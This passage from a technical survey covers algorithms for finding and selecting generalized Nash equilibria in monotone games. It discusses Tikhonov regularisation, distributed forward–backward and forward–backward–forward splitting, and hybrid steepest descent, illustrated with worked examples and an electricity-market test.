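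Even if the operator cares only about the players' decisions, the method also requires φ to grow without bound in the multipliers and auxiliary variables. In the experiments, φ therefore included 0.001 times the squares of these variables. This term can shift the selected equilibrium slightly.

*Tikhonov regularization for monotone v-GNE problems with non-linear constraints* (Tatarenko and Hacker, 2026) avoids both the inner loop and the multipliers, and allows non-linear shared constraints. Each iteration takes a regularised gradient step with φ = ‖x‖²/2, picks one shared constraint at random, replaces it with a linear approximation, and projects onto the result. In one variant, the players can do this projection separately once they share a single number. The iterates converge in mean square to the v-GNE with the smallest norm, but no convergence rate is known, because the assumptions do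 not limit how slowly x_ε approaches that point.

Their first test resembles the common-cost game. Two power plants with outputs x1 and x2 must together meet a demand of 2, and both pay the same charge for any imbalance. A joint emission limit requires 2x1² + x2²/2 ≤ 2. The v-GNEs are the points (t, 2 − t) with t between 0 and 0.8. Transmission losses are proportional to x1² + x2², which ranges from 2.08 at (0.8, 1.2) to 4 at (0, 2).

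Two standard methods without regularisation reached an equilibrium after a median of 71 and 61 evaluations of the players' gradients. Which equilibrium they reached depended on the starting point, and only 4 of the 20 runs ended near the one with the lowest losses. Tatarenko and Hacker's method approached that equilibrium from all 20 starting points, but they ran it for 150,000 iterations to reach a similar accuracy.

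In a larger test with 30 suppliers and 200 shared constraints, their method was 2.0 to 4.5 times faster than the same two competitors, because each iteration handles only one constraint. But they started it with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁹, which was too small for the iterates to approach the smallest-norm equilibrium during the run, so the speedup is evidence only about finding some equilibrium, not about selecting the best one.

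## Distributed computation by operator splitting (2017 to 2026)

Most of the algorithms described so far run on one computer that holds every player's cost function and constraints. This is often impractical in a large power grid or communication network. *A distributed primal-dual algorithm for computation of generalized Nash equilibria* (Yi and Pavel, 2017) gives four reasons: every player has to exchange data with the central computer, the computation may be too large for it, the system depends on it to keep running, and players have to hand over data they may want to keep private. In the paper's distributed algorithm, each player works with its own data and exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network.

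### Private data in a game of complete information

Players can keep their data private in a game of complete information because privacy affects how they compute the equilibrium, not how it is defined. The costs are fixed and the players have no beliefs about one another's types, so the algorithm searches for the same v-GNE that a central computer with all the data would find. In a game of incomplete information, players would minimise expected costs given their beliefs, and the equilibria would be different.

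The players must follow the algorithm honestly. If player 2 in the resource game doubles its gradients, the result moves to (2/3, 1/3), as if its cost function had doubled. Player 2's true cost falls from 0.0625 to about 0.028, and player 1 cannot check because it never sees player 2's cost function.

Algorithms also differ in what players can observe of their rivals' current decisions. With full information, each player sees the current decisions of all rivals that affect its cost, but need not see those of other rivals. With partial information, it receives information only from its neighbours and has to estimate the rest. Yi and Pavel assume full information. In their algorithm, players can exchange multipliers over a different network, as long as it connects them all.

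### Operators, zeros and fixed points

An operator B assigns to each point x a set B(x) of vectors, which may contain one vector, many or none. It is monotone if

(u − v)·(x − y) ≥ 0 whenever u is in B(x) and v is in B(y).

For a single-valued operator, this is the condition that defines a monotone game. A zero of B is a point x for which B(x) contains the zero vector. A fixed point of a map T is a point x with T(x) = x.

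Operators with several values are useful because they can represent constraints. The normal cone N_X(x) of a convex set X contains every vector v with v·(y − x) ≤ 0 for all y in X, and is empty if x is outside X. If X is the set of numbers up to 0.7, the normal cone is {0} below 0.7 and consists of all non-negative numbers at 0.7. A solution x of the VI of F over X lies in X and satisfies F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X. This means that −F(x) belongs to N_X(x), so x is a zero of F + N_X.

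Operator splitting finds a zero of a sum by handling its parts separately. Suppose we want a zero of C + B, where C has a single value at each point. Forward–backward splitting repeats

x^(k+1) = (Id + τB)^(−1)(x^k − τC(x^k)),

where Id is the identity map and τ is a positive step size. The forward step evaluates C at the current point. The backward step then finds the new point y for which y + τB(y) contains the result. A fixed point satisfies x − τC(x) ∈ x + τB(x), which says exactly that x is a zero of C + B.

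If B is the normal cone of X, the backward step is the projection onto X. For example, player 1 in the resource game minimises (x1 − 1)² subject to x1 ≤ 0.7 when player 2 holds 0.3. Starting at 0 with τ = 1/4, the first forward step gives 0.5. The second gives 0.75, which the projection reduces to 0.7, and the method stays there.

The usual convergence proof requires C to be cocoercive, meaning that for some β > 0,

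(C(x) − C(y))·(x − y) ≥ β‖C(x) − C(y)‖² for all x and y.

Expanding the square shows why this helps:

‖(x − τC(x)) − (y − τC(y))‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² − τ(2β − τ)‖C(x) − C(y)‖².

If τ is below 2β, a forward step therefore never moves two points further apart, and neither does a backward step with a monotone B. So the iterates never move further from any zero of C + B. If F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz continuous with constant ℓ, meaning that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖, then it is cocoercive with β = μ/ℓ².

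### One multiplier held in many copies

Projecting onto the common feasible set would still require all the players' data, so Yi and Pavel work with the KKT conditions instead. Suppose the shared constraints are Ax ≤ b, and player i knows only its own columns A_i of A and a vector b_i, where the b_i sum to b. Its decision must also lie in its own convex set Ω_i.

No coordinator announces the common multipliers, so each player keeps its own copy λ_i and an auxiliary variable ν_i, as in the semi-decentralised Tikhonov method. Let w_ij be a positive weight if players i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise, with w_ij = w_ji, and define

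(Lλ)_i = Σ_j w_ij(λ_i − λ_j).

The quantity (Lλ)_i measures how much player i's copy differs from its neighbours' copies. If the network is connected, these quantities are all zero only when all copies are equal. Their sum over all players is zero whatever the copies are.

The v-GNE conditions then become, for every player i,

0 ∈ ∇_i θ_i(x) + A_iᵀλ_i + N_Ωi(x_i),

0 = −(Lλ)_i,

0 ∈ b_i − A_i x_i + (Lν)_i + (Lλ)_i + N_+(λ_i),

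where N_+ is the normal cone of the non-negative vectors. The second line makes the copies equal to a common λ. When we add up the third line over all players, the network terms cancel and leave Ax ≤ b together with complementary slackness for λ. With the first line, these are the KKT conditions of a v-GNE.

The auxiliary variables let players exchange parts of the limit. If each player in the resource game starts with an allowance of 1/2, then at the v-GNE (3/4, 1/4) player 1 exceeds its allowance by 1/4 and player 2 leaves 1/4 unused. With a weight of 1 between them, the third line requires ν1 − ν2 = 1/4. Player 2 passes this amount to player 1, and neither needs to know the other's allowance.

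### Preconditioned forward–backward splitting

Yi and Pavel divide these terms between two monotone operators. The forward part contains the cost gradients, the constants b_i and the term (Lλ)_i in the third line. The backward part contains everything else. An ordinary backward step would link all the new decisions and multipliers, so the players could not compute it separately. Yi and Pavel therefore replace the usual distance with a weighted one, whose matrix Φ cancels these links. This is the preconditioning. Each iteration then has three updates:

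x_i^(k+1) = P_Ωi[x_i^k − τ_i(∇_i θ_i(x^k) + A_iᵀλ_i^k)],

ν_i^(k+1) = ν_i^k + ρ_i(Lλ^k)_i,

λ_i^(k+1) = max{0, λ_i^k + σ_i[A_i(2x_i^(k+1) − x_i^k) − b_i − (Lλ^k)_i − (L(2ν^(k+1) − ν^k))_i]}.

The player first moves against the gradient of its own cost plus the price of the resource it uses. It then adjusts ν_i according to its disagreement with its neighbours. Finally, it raises its multiplier if its use exceeds its adjusted allowance, and moves the multiplier towards its neighbours' values.

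Each iteration requires two rounds of messages. In the first, player i observes the decisions that affect its cost and receives its neighbours' multipliers. In the second, it receives its neighbours' new auxiliary variables. No player sends its cost function, its set Ω_i or its matrix A_i.

Yi and Pavel prove convergence if F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz continuous with constant ℓ. Let d_i be the sum of player i's network weights and d* the largest of these sums. The forward part is then cocoercive with β = min{1/(2d*), μ/ℓ²}. The players choose a common number δ > 1/(2β) and step sizes

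τ_i ≤ 1/(c_i + δ), ρ_i ≤ 1/(2d_i + δ) and σ_i ≤ 1/(r_i + 2d_i + δ),

where c_i and r_i are the largest column sum and row sum of the absolute values in A_i. Players can choose their step sizes independently once they know δ, but somebody has to know enough about the whole game to bound μ and ℓ.

In the resource game, μ = ℓ = 2 and β = 1/2, so the step sizes must be below 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. The table shows a run with step sizes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, starting at the GNE (1/2, 1/2) with each player's own multiplier and equal allowances.

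| Iteration | x1 | x2 | λ1 | λ2 | ν1 − ν2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.676 | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.262 |
| limit | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Neither player would move from the starting point unilaterally. They move because their copies of the multiplier differ. Once player 2's copy rises, it penalises player 2's use of the resource, and player 2 gives some up. Total use happens to stay at the limit in this run, but the method guarantees feasibility only at convergence. From (0, 0) with zero multipliers, the first step would give (0.8, 0.4), which exceeds the limit.

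*Projected-gradient algorithms for Generalized Equilibrium seeking in Aggregative Games* (Belgioioso and Grammatico, 2018) shows that two existing projected-gradient methods are preconditioned forward–backward methods. These methods apply to aggregative games, where each player's cost depends on its rivals only through an aggregate such as total demand. *An asynchronous, forward-backward, distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm* (2019) extends the approach to players who update at different times.

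### Forward–backward–forward splitting

Monotonicity of the pseudogradient alone does not guarantee that forward–backward splitting converges. The unconstrained zero-sum game with costs x1x2 and −x1x2 is a counterexample. Its pseudogradient, F(x) = (x2, −x1), is always at right angles to x, so a forward step from any point other than the equilibrium at (0, 0) moves away from it. With a step size of 1/2, each step increases the distance by about 12%.

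Franci, Staudigl and Grammatico (2019), in *Distributed forward-backward (half) forward algorithms for generalized Nash equilibrium seeking*, remove the need for cocoercivity by adding a correction. Let w = (x, ν, λ) be the list of all variables, and let D(w) be the right-hand sides of the three equilibrium conditions without the normal cones. Each iteration consists of

w̃^k = P[w^k − γD(w^k)],

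w^(k+1) = w̃^k + γ(D(w^k) − D(w̃^k)).

The projection P keeps each x_i in Ω_i and each λ_i non-negative. The first line takes a trial step, and the second replaces the direction used in that step with the direction at the trial point. In the zero-sum game, the corrected step with γ = 1/2 reduces the distance from the equilibrium by about 10%.

F now only needs to be monotone and Lipschitz continuous. The step size must be below 1/L_D, where L_D is a Lipschitz constant of D. Franci and colleagues use L_D = ℓ + 2‖A‖ + 3‖L‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest norm of any A_i and ‖L‖ is at most 2d*. For the resource game, this gives L_D = 10 and a step size below 0.1, a much tighter limit than for the forward–backward method. Players can use different step sizes if each is below the limit.

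The correction requires a second round of communication. In the first round, players send their current decisions, multipliers and auxiliary variables. In the second, they send the trial values of all three, and each player calculates its cost gradient again. The correction can also move a decision slightly outside Ω_i, although the trial decision is always inside.

Franci and colleagues compared the methods on strongly monotone games with 20 companies that sell in seven markets with limited capacity. Forward–backward–forward splitting took fewer iterations than the forward–backward method but more computing time. They also tested a variant that leaves the cost gradients out of the correction. It needs only one gradient calculation per iteration, but its convergence proof again requires strong monotonicity.

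### Non-linear constraints and partial information

These methods assume linear shared constraints, and a non-linear one causes difficulty even when F is well behaved. For the constraint x1² + x2² ≤ 1, player i's condition contains the term 2x_iλ_i, which changes with x_i at the rate 2λ_i. Because λ_i has no fixed upper limit, D has no global Lipschitz constant, so no constant step size is guaranteed to be small enough.

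*A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad, 2026) avoids the problem by working only with the players' decisions. It defines a smooth penalty Ψ(x), such as half the sum of the squared constraint violations. If the game has a feasible decision, the feasible decisions are exactly the minimisers of Ψ over the players' own sets. Finding a v-GNE therefore means solving the VI of F over these minimisers. This two-level problem has the same form as the selection problem in Tikhonov regularisation, with F in place of ∇φ.

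When all players know the joint decision, the update is

x^(t+1) = P_Ω[x^t − γ∇Ψ(x^t) − ηε_t F(x^t)], with ε_t = E/(t + 1)^e.

Here γ, η and E are positive constants, e is between 0 and 1, and P_Ω projects each player's decision onto its own set. If ε were fixed, the players would settle at an equilibrium of a game with a smooth penalty, and that equilibrium can exceed the limit for any finite penalty. Reducing ε has the same effect as raising the penalty, but it allows γ to stay constant. If ∇Ψ is Lipschitz continuous with constant L_Ψ, γ must be below 2/L_Ψ.

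How fast the method converges depends on an error bound like the one for the Levenberg–Marquardt method, this time for the distance to the feasible set X:

dist(x, X) ≤ κ‖max{0, g(x)}‖.

A local bound, in which κ may depend on the bounded region considered, holds under Slater's condition. With e = 2/3, the squared distance to the v-GNE is then O(1/t^(2/3)). A global bound, with one κ for all of Ω, holds if, for instance, all the constraints are linear, or if Slater's condition holds and the players' own sets are bounded. The rate then improves to O(1/t) with e = 1 and E > 1/(ημ).

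These rates are for the squared distance, so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the distance itself takes about 1,000 times as many iterations at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second.

The distributed version handles partial information. Each player keeps an estimate of everyone's decision and repeats three steps:

1. Average its estimates with those of its neighbours.
2. Update its own decision with the gradients of the penalty and of its own cost, and project the result onto its own set.
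3. Update its estimates of the other decisions with the penalty gradient alone, and project them onto boxes that everyone knows.

If the players' own sets are bounded and the local error bound holds, this version also reaches O(1/t) for e = 1 and a large enough E. The players exchange no multipliers, but they give up some of the privacy in Yi and Pavel's method, because each player has to know all the shared constraints in full to calculate the penalty gradient for every decision. Message size also grows with the total number of decision variables in the game.

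Tatarenko and colleagues tested the central version on 20 random games with 30 variables and 500 non-linear shared constraints, three of which were binding at the v-GNE. In the same computing time, it came closer to the v-GNE than both a multiplier-based method and one that projected onto the common feasible set. The distributed version also outperformed two variants of an earlier multiplier-based method on games with 100 variables and 300 linear constraints. In that comparison, they raised one of the earlier method's parameters far above its proven limit because the limit was very conservative. They ran their own method with e = 2/3, for which the theorems guarantee only the slower rate.

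All these results require convex shared constraints. *Local Generalized Nash Equilibria with Nonconvex Coupling Constraints* (Scarabaggio, Carli and colleagues, 2025) defines a local equilibrium for non-convex shared constraints and computes it centrally.

### Dependence on the starting point

Yi and Pavel's theorem and the 2026 method assume strong monotonicity, so there is only one v-GNE. Forward–backward–forward splitting also works for monotone games with many v-GNEs. Benenati and colleagues point out that the preconditioned forward–backward method does too, if F is cocoercive and the shared constraints are linear. In these cases the algorithm determines which equilibrium the players reach, and it does not use φ.

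Franci and colleagues prove that the fixed points of their iteration are exactly the zeros of the equilibrium conditions. Players who start at a v-GNE with matching multipliers and auxiliary variables therefore stay there, however bad it is for the system. Franci and colleagues also prove that, in a suitably weighted distance, the iterates never move further from any zero, so once they are close to one v-GNE and its multipliers, they cannot move along the set to a better one.

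The common-cost game, in which every split of the unit is an equilibrium, makes this easy to see. Leave out the shared limit, which does not change the equilibria. Both components of F are then always equal, so with small steps either splitting method changes x1 and x2 by the same amount and preserves their difference:

| Start | Equilibrium reached | (x1² + x2²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
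| (0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.26 |
| (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 |

A system operator who wants to minimise the quantity in the last column gets the best equilibrium only if the players happen to start with equal amounts. Benenati and colleagues keep the same splitting operators but follow each iteration with a small step that lowers φ.

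## A single-loop algorithm for the optimal variational equilibrium (2022 to 2023)

The small step comes from the hybrid steepest descent method, which Isao Yamada introduced in 2001 for choosing among the fixed points of a map. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico used it for aggregative games in their 2022 conference paper *On the optimal selection of generalized Nash equilibria*. Their journal paper on optimal selection and tracking, first posted in March 2022 and published in 2023, covers monotone games more generally.

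### A small step after every iteration

Let ω contain the players' decisions together with the multipliers and auxiliary variables that the algorithm uses. Let T be a map whose fixed points are the v-GNEs with matching multipliers, such as one iteration of a splitting method. The hybrid steepest descent method repeats

ω^(k+1) = T(ω^k) − β_k ∇φ(T(ω^k)).

T moves the players towards equilibrium and does not depend on φ. The second term then moves them a short distance in the direction in which φ falls fastest, even if this takes them away from equilibrium. The step sizes β_k are positive and shrink towards zero, so T gradually dominates.

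In the common-cost game, every split of one unit is an equilibrium and the operator wants to minimise φ = (x1² + x2²)/2. Suppose T is the projection onto the line x1 + x2 = 1 and the algorithm starts at (1, 0), one of the two worst equilibria. Since ∇φ(x) = x, each step projects the players' decisions onto the line and then multiplies both decisions by 1 − β_k. The projection preserves the difference x1 − x2, so each step multiplies that difference by 1 − β_k.

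With β_k = 1/(k+1) for k = 1, 2, …, the difference after k steps is

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…(k/(k+1)) = 1/(k+1).

At the projected point T(x), player 1's share is then 0.5/(k+1) away from 1/2, so the method converges to the best equilibrium. With β_k = 1/(k+1)², the difference after k steps is (k+2)/(2k+2), which stays above 1/2.

| Steps | T(x) with β_k = 1/(k+1) | T(x) with β_k = 1/(k+1)² |
|---|---|---|
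| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.875, 0.125) |
| 3 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.8125, 0.1875) |
| 9 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.775, 0.225) |
| 99 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.7525, 0.2475) |
| limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The steps 1/(k+1)² have a finite sum, so ∇φ can move the players only a limited distance in total, and they stall at (3/4, 1/4). The sum of the β_k therefore has to be infinite.

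The steps must also shrink, because each one takes the players off the line and leaves a fraction β_k of the resource unused. A projection removes this error completely at the next step, but players usually cannot compute a projection onto the set of equilibria. The maps they can compute remove only part of the error.

### The algorithm for aggregative games

In the conference paper, player i's cost is a function of its own decision plus a term x_i·Σ C_ij x_j, where the matrix C_ij describes how player j's decision affects player i. The shared constraints are linear, Σ A_i x_i ≤ b. The map T is a preconditioned proximal-point step, which has two parts:

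1. Each player chooses x̂_i to minimise its cost plus λ·A_i x̂_i, the price of the resources it uses, plus (ρ_i/2)‖x̂_i − x_i‖². It treats its rivals' current decisions as fixed.
2. An aggregator collects the new decisions and replaces λ with max{0, λ + τ(Σ A_i(2x̂_i − x_i) − b)}.

(In the second part, the printed algorithm has x̂_i, but the map in the convergence proof requires 2x̂_i − x_i.) The players and the aggregator then take the step that lowers φ. If all the matrices C_ij are equal, players need to know only the average decision, not each rival's.

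The common-cost game belongs to this class. With ρ_i = 2, the players' new decisions are

x̂_1 = (1 + 2x1 − x2)/3 and x̂_2 = (1 + 2x2 − x1)/3.

This map preserves x1 − x2 and moves x two-thirds of the way to the line x1 + x2 = 1. If β_k stays at 0.1, the difference between the players still vanishes, but T(x) settles at (0.476, 0.476), which leaves nearly 5% of the resource unused. The unused share shrinks to zero if β_k does.

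The point (0.476, 0.476) is also the Tikhonov solution for ε = 0.1. Benenati (2025) explains the connection in the doctoral thesis *Optimal Selection and Control in Monotone and Dynamic Games*. For one choice of T, a hybrid steepest descent step is a single forward–backward step on the regularised game with weight β_k. Tikhonov regularisation would instead solve that game almost completely. Benenati notes that this choice of T is useful only for theory, because players cannot compute it separately.

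The conference paper requires C_ij to be the transpose of C_ji, which excludes games such as the zero-sum game with costs x1x2 and −x1x2. Under this symmetry, the pseudogradient is the gradient of a single function, which is convex because the game is monotone. The v-GNEs are the minimisers of this function over the common feasible set, so the selection problem is to choose among the solutions of an ordinary convex optimisation problem.

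Benenati and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 random games in which six players use three utilities whose prices rise with total use. They ran each game from 20 random starting points and compared the results with those of the same algorithm without the φ step. Without that step, the equilibria depended strongly on the starting point, and most had a higher φ. The amount by which selection lowered φ also varied from game to game.

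They used step sizes of the form β_k = 0.1/k^p. With a small p, the players took longer to approach equilibrium. With a large p, φ could take very long to fall. The convergence theorem allows any p above 1/2 and up to 1, but these choices can differ enormously in practice. In the common-cost game, the number of steps needed to reduce the difference between the players by 90% depends on p as follows:

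| p | Steps |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 310 |
| 0.8 | about 4,900 |
| 1 | about 5 billion |

### Quasi-shrinking operators

For the method to work, T must pull the players towards equilibrium more strongly than the φ steps push them away. It is not enough for T to be quasi-nonexpansive, meaning that it never increases the distance to any of its fixed points. For example, a quarter turn around the origin is quasi-nonexpansive and has the origin as its only fixed point, but repeating it moves the players in a circle without bringing them any closer to the origin.

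Yamada and Nobuhiko Ogura therefore used a stronger property. Let Fix T be the set of fixed points, and let C be a closed convex set that contains at least one of them. The shrinkage function D(r) is the smallest value (strictly, the infimum) of

dist(x, Fix T) − dist(T(x), Fix T)

over all points x in C whose distance from Fix T is at least r. A quasi-nonexpansive map is quasi-shrinking on C if D(r) is zero only for r = 0. One application of T then makes at least some guaranteed amount of progress from any point at distance r or more. For a projection, D(r) = r, because a single application covers the whole distance. For the map in the common-cost game that moves two-thirds of the way, D(r) = 2r/3. For the quarter turn, D(r) = 0 for every r.

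Write a_k for the distance from ω^k to Fix T, and suppose that the gradient of φ never exceeds U in length. Then

a_(k+1) ≤ a_k − D(a_k) + β_k U.

The distance falls whenever D(a_k) is larger than β_k U. As β_k shrinks, this holds at ever smaller distances, so the iterates approach the set of equilibria. Meanwhile, the φ steps, whose sizes sum to infinity, keep moving the iterates along the set towards its best point.

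Forward–backward–forward splitting satisfies the requirement. Recall that it takes a trial step to a point ω̃ and then corrects it. If the step size is γ and the single-valued part of the equilibrium conditions has Lipschitz constant L, every solution ω* satisfies

‖T(ω) − ω*‖² ≤ ‖ω − ω*‖² − (1 − γ²L²)‖ω̃ − ω‖².

If γ is less than 1/L, each iteration therefore brings the players closer to every solution, unless the trial step has zero length, which happens only at a solution.

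Benenati and colleagues use an inequality of this kind to prove that T is quasi-shrinking on any bounded set C of the type described. Suppose D(r) were zero for some positive r. Then C would contain a sequence of points, all at least r away from the solutions, along which the progress made by T tended to zero. By the inequality, the trial steps from these points would become arbitrarily short. Because C is closed and bounded, the sequence would have a limit point in C, and by continuity the trial step from that point would have zero length. The limit point would therefore be a solution at least r away from every solution, which is impossible.

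The published conditions allow γ = 1/L, but the inequality must be strict. In the zero-sum game with costs x1x2 and −x1x2, L is 1, and with γ = 1 the forward–backward–forward step rotates the iterate by exactly a quarter turn, so it gets no closer to the equilibrium.

Forward–reflected–backward splitting also finds v-GNEs of monotone games, and it saves a gradient calculation by reusing the one from the previous iteration. But it is not quasi-nonexpansive, so a single iteration can move the players away from equilibrium. In the same zero-sum game with a step size of 0.4, the first iteration increases the distance from (0, 0) by about 8%, although later ones reduce it. The shrinkage argument therefore does not apply, and the existing theorem does not guarantee that combining this method with φ steps would work, although it might.

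### The algorithm for monotone games

In the journal paper, the algorithm has one loop. In each iteration:

1. The players carry out one forward–backward–forward iteration, T, with its two rounds of messages.
2. They send the results to a coordinator, which returns to each player its part of ∇φ.
3. Each player moves all its variables by −β_k times that gradient.

Step 2 is unnecessary if φ is a sum of terms that each involve only one player's variables, because each player can then calculate its own part of the gradient. The measure of wear and tear x1² + x2² is such a sum. An operator who wants to keep total use close to a target q might choose (x1 + x2 − q)², whose gradient depends on both decisions. Benenati points out that the players can still do without a coordinator if each can calculate its part of the gradient from its neighbours' information.

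The convergence theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Each player's cost is convex in its own decision, and each player's own feasible set is convex and compact.
- The shared constraints have the form Σ g_i(x_i) ≤ 0 with convex functions g_i, and Slater's condition holds.
- The pseudogradient is monotone and Lipschitz continuous.
- φ is convex and has a Lipschitz continuous gradient.
- The β_k tend to zero and have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares is finite, which the proof uses to keep the iterates bounded.

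The distance from ω^k to the set of optimal solutions then tends to zero. Benenati and colleagues also state that the decisions converge to an optimal v-GNE. This follows if there is only one optimal v-GNE. If there are several, the distance result alone does not rule out that the iterates keep moving among them.

Two steps in the proof need repair. The proof relies on the solution set being bounded, but the equilibrium conditions involve the auxiliary variables ν_i only through differences between neighbours. Adding the same vector to every ν_i therefore gives another solution, so the set is unbounded. This is easy to fix if φ depends only on the players' decisions. In that case the algorithm never changes the sum of the ν_i, each divided by its own step size, so one can apply the argument only to solutions with the same weighted sum as the starting point.

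The other difficulty arises only with non-linear shared constraints, because the Lipschitz constant then grows with the multipliers. The proof uses a bound that holds for the multipliers at a solution, but they could exceed it before the algorithm converges.

Benenati and colleagues prove a similar theorem for cocoercive pseudogradients and linear shared constraints. In this theorem, T is the preconditioned forward–backward step, which needs fewer messages.

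Later work changes both parts of the method. *Hierarchical Nash Equilibrium over Variational Equilibria via Fixed-point Set Expression* (2024) and Matsuo and colleagues replace T(ω) with the average (1 − α)ω + αT(ω), where α is between 0 and 1. If T is the quarter turn, averaging with α = 1/2 reduces the distance from the origin by 29% at each step. They also replace φ with a second game. After each averaged step, every player moves against the gradient of its own second cost function, so the players look for an equilibrium of the second game among the v-GNEs of the first. If every second cost function is φ, this is the original selection problem.

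### An electricity market on 13 buses

Benenati and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated electricity market based on the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a standard model of a small distribution network. Each bus, or connection point, has one player with a battery or a generator. For each hour of the next day, the player decides how much power to generate, buy from the main grid, draw from storage and trade with its partners. It also chooses the voltage phase angle at its bus. The price of power from the main grid depends on how much all players buy.

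The shared constraints include the grid's operating limits and a linear approximation of how power flows through the network. They also require that, in every trade, one partner sells exactly what the other buys.

The selection function is a weighted sum of squares that penalises generation below the maximum, purchases from the main grid, phase differences, line flows, trades and battery use. A further term penalises large multipliers and auxiliary variables. In the test, line flows had a large weight because the operator wanted the lines to last longer.

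The algorithm found a v-GNE where φ was 10.8% lower than with standard forward–backward–forward splitting, and less power flowed through the lines. Both outcomes were equilibria, so the operator got this improvement without asking any player to act against its own interest.

The 10.8% figure is hard to interpret beyond that. Starting the standard algorithm from another point could make it larger or smaller. It also depends on how φ is written, since adding a constant to φ would change the percentage without changing either equilibrium. Benenati and colleagues do not convert the improvement into money or years of service. The test covers one network on one simulated day.

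### Tracking an equilibrium that moves

Electricity demand varies during the day, so the best equilibrium changes while the players are computing it. Benenati and colleagues adapt the method by restarting it at regular intervals. At each time t, the players start from their previous result, run K iterations for the current game and selection function φ_t, and apply the new result at time t + 1. The step size β stays constant because it could not shrink to zero within K iterations.

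Let ω*_t be the optimal solution at time t, and suppose it never moves by more than δ from one time to the next. The theorem assumes that every φ_t is strongly convex with constant σ and has a gradient with Lipschitz constant ℓ_φ, and that one shrinkage function works for all the games. For any γ > 0, a small enough β and a large enough K then ensure that, in the long run,

‖ω_t − ω*_t‖² ≤ (γ + δ²)/(1/2 − α),

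where α = (1 − τ)^K and τ = 1 − √(1 − β(2σ − βℓ_φ²)).

Here γ measures the error due to the constant step size, and is not the step size of the splitting method. Reducing β allows a smaller γ, but it also brings τ closer to zero, so K has to grow to keep α below 1/2. More computation cannot remove δ, because the players always act on the previous game. Even if γ and α were zero, the bound on the distance would be √2·δ.

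This bound is far from tight. Suppose the common-cost game does not change, so that δ = 0, and T is the projection onto the line. To guarantee a final distance of at most 0.01, the recipe in the proof requires β ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ and K > 300,000, but about 460 iterations from (1, 0) with β = 0.01 are enough. The recipe is also unusable in most games, because the shrinkage function is typically unknown, as Benenati's thesis acknowledges.

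In the second electricity test, the players solved a new game every 15 minutes for a day, for a total of 96 games. The selection function put a high weight on the flow through the line between buses 632 and 671 from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The method achieved a significantly lower φ than standard forward–backward–forward splitting and brought the players about as close to equilibrium.

Each iteration took about 15 ms in a MATLAB simulation, so about 60,000 iterations fit into 15 minutes. Message delays in a real network would make each iteration longer. Benenati and colleagues tested values of K up to 90,000, which would take 22.5 minutes, and also gave the standard algorithm 90,000 iterations per game. The runs with the largest K therefore take longer than this market allows in real time, but they show what more computation would achieve.

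More iterations sometimes made φ higher. With a small K, the players are still close to the point that minimises φ without regard to equilibrium. T brings them to an equilibrium only later, and φ is higher there. A low φ is therefore a good result only if the players are also close to equilibrium.

The tracked decisions can also violate the shared constraints. Benenati and colleagues bound the violation by a constant times the square root of the error bound above. To keep a power line within its physical limit, the operator would have to set a lower limit in the game, but it is hard to say how much lower because the error bound is loose.

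### How much of the open problem this solves

Benenati and colleagues call computing a specific GNE, such as the best one for the system, a fundamental open problem in monotone games, and state that they solve it. Their claim is largely justified for v-GNEs and convex selection functions, apart from the repairs to the proof. Earlier distributed algorithms for games with shared constraints reached an arbitrary v-GNE or one of a special kind, such as the one with the smallest norm.

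Kaushik and Yousefian's regularised method was an earlier single-loop method for the task. It applies if a central computer can project onto the common feasible set, because the v-GNEs solve a VI over that set, although the journal paper sets the method aside as suitable only for games without shared constraints. Benenati and colleagues added a way to divide the work among the players.

The paper's title and abstract refer to generalised Nash equilibria, but the algorithm searches only among variational ones. In the two-player resource game, it returns (3/4, 1/4) whatever φ is, even for the operator worried about wear and tear, who would prefer (1/2, 1/2). Benenati's thesis is more cautious. It describes computing a generic GNE as an unsolved problem, even without the requirement to find the best one, and then restricts the question to v-GNEs.

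Requiring φ to be convex excludes some natural goals, such as maximising the combined data rate in the power-control example. The monotonicity requirement also excludes games with several isolated v-GNEs, where selection may matter most.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. It describes only the limit, and it applies both to step sizes that need 310 steps and to ones that need 5 billion. It doesn't provide a stopping rule either. The players can measure how far they are from equilibrium by checking how much T would still move them, but they have no way to measure how far φ is from its best equilibrium value. Both the conference paper and the journal paper leave the rate to future work. An operator with a central computer can already get a rate from Samadi and Yousefian's method, as long as the feasible set is bounded and easy to project onto.

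## Selecting from the full set of equilibria (2011 to 2026)

Suppose the operator of the two-player resource game wants both players to use the same amount, and therefore minimises φ = (x1 − x2)². The GNEs are the points (α, 1 − α) with 1/2 ≤ α ≤ 1, where φ = (2α − 1)², so the best GNE is (1/2, 1/2), with φ = 0. This is not a v-GNE because the players' multipliers there differ (they are 1 and 0). An algorithm that searches only v-GNEs therefore returns (3/4, 1/4), with φ = 1/4.

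### Weights, surcharges and quotas

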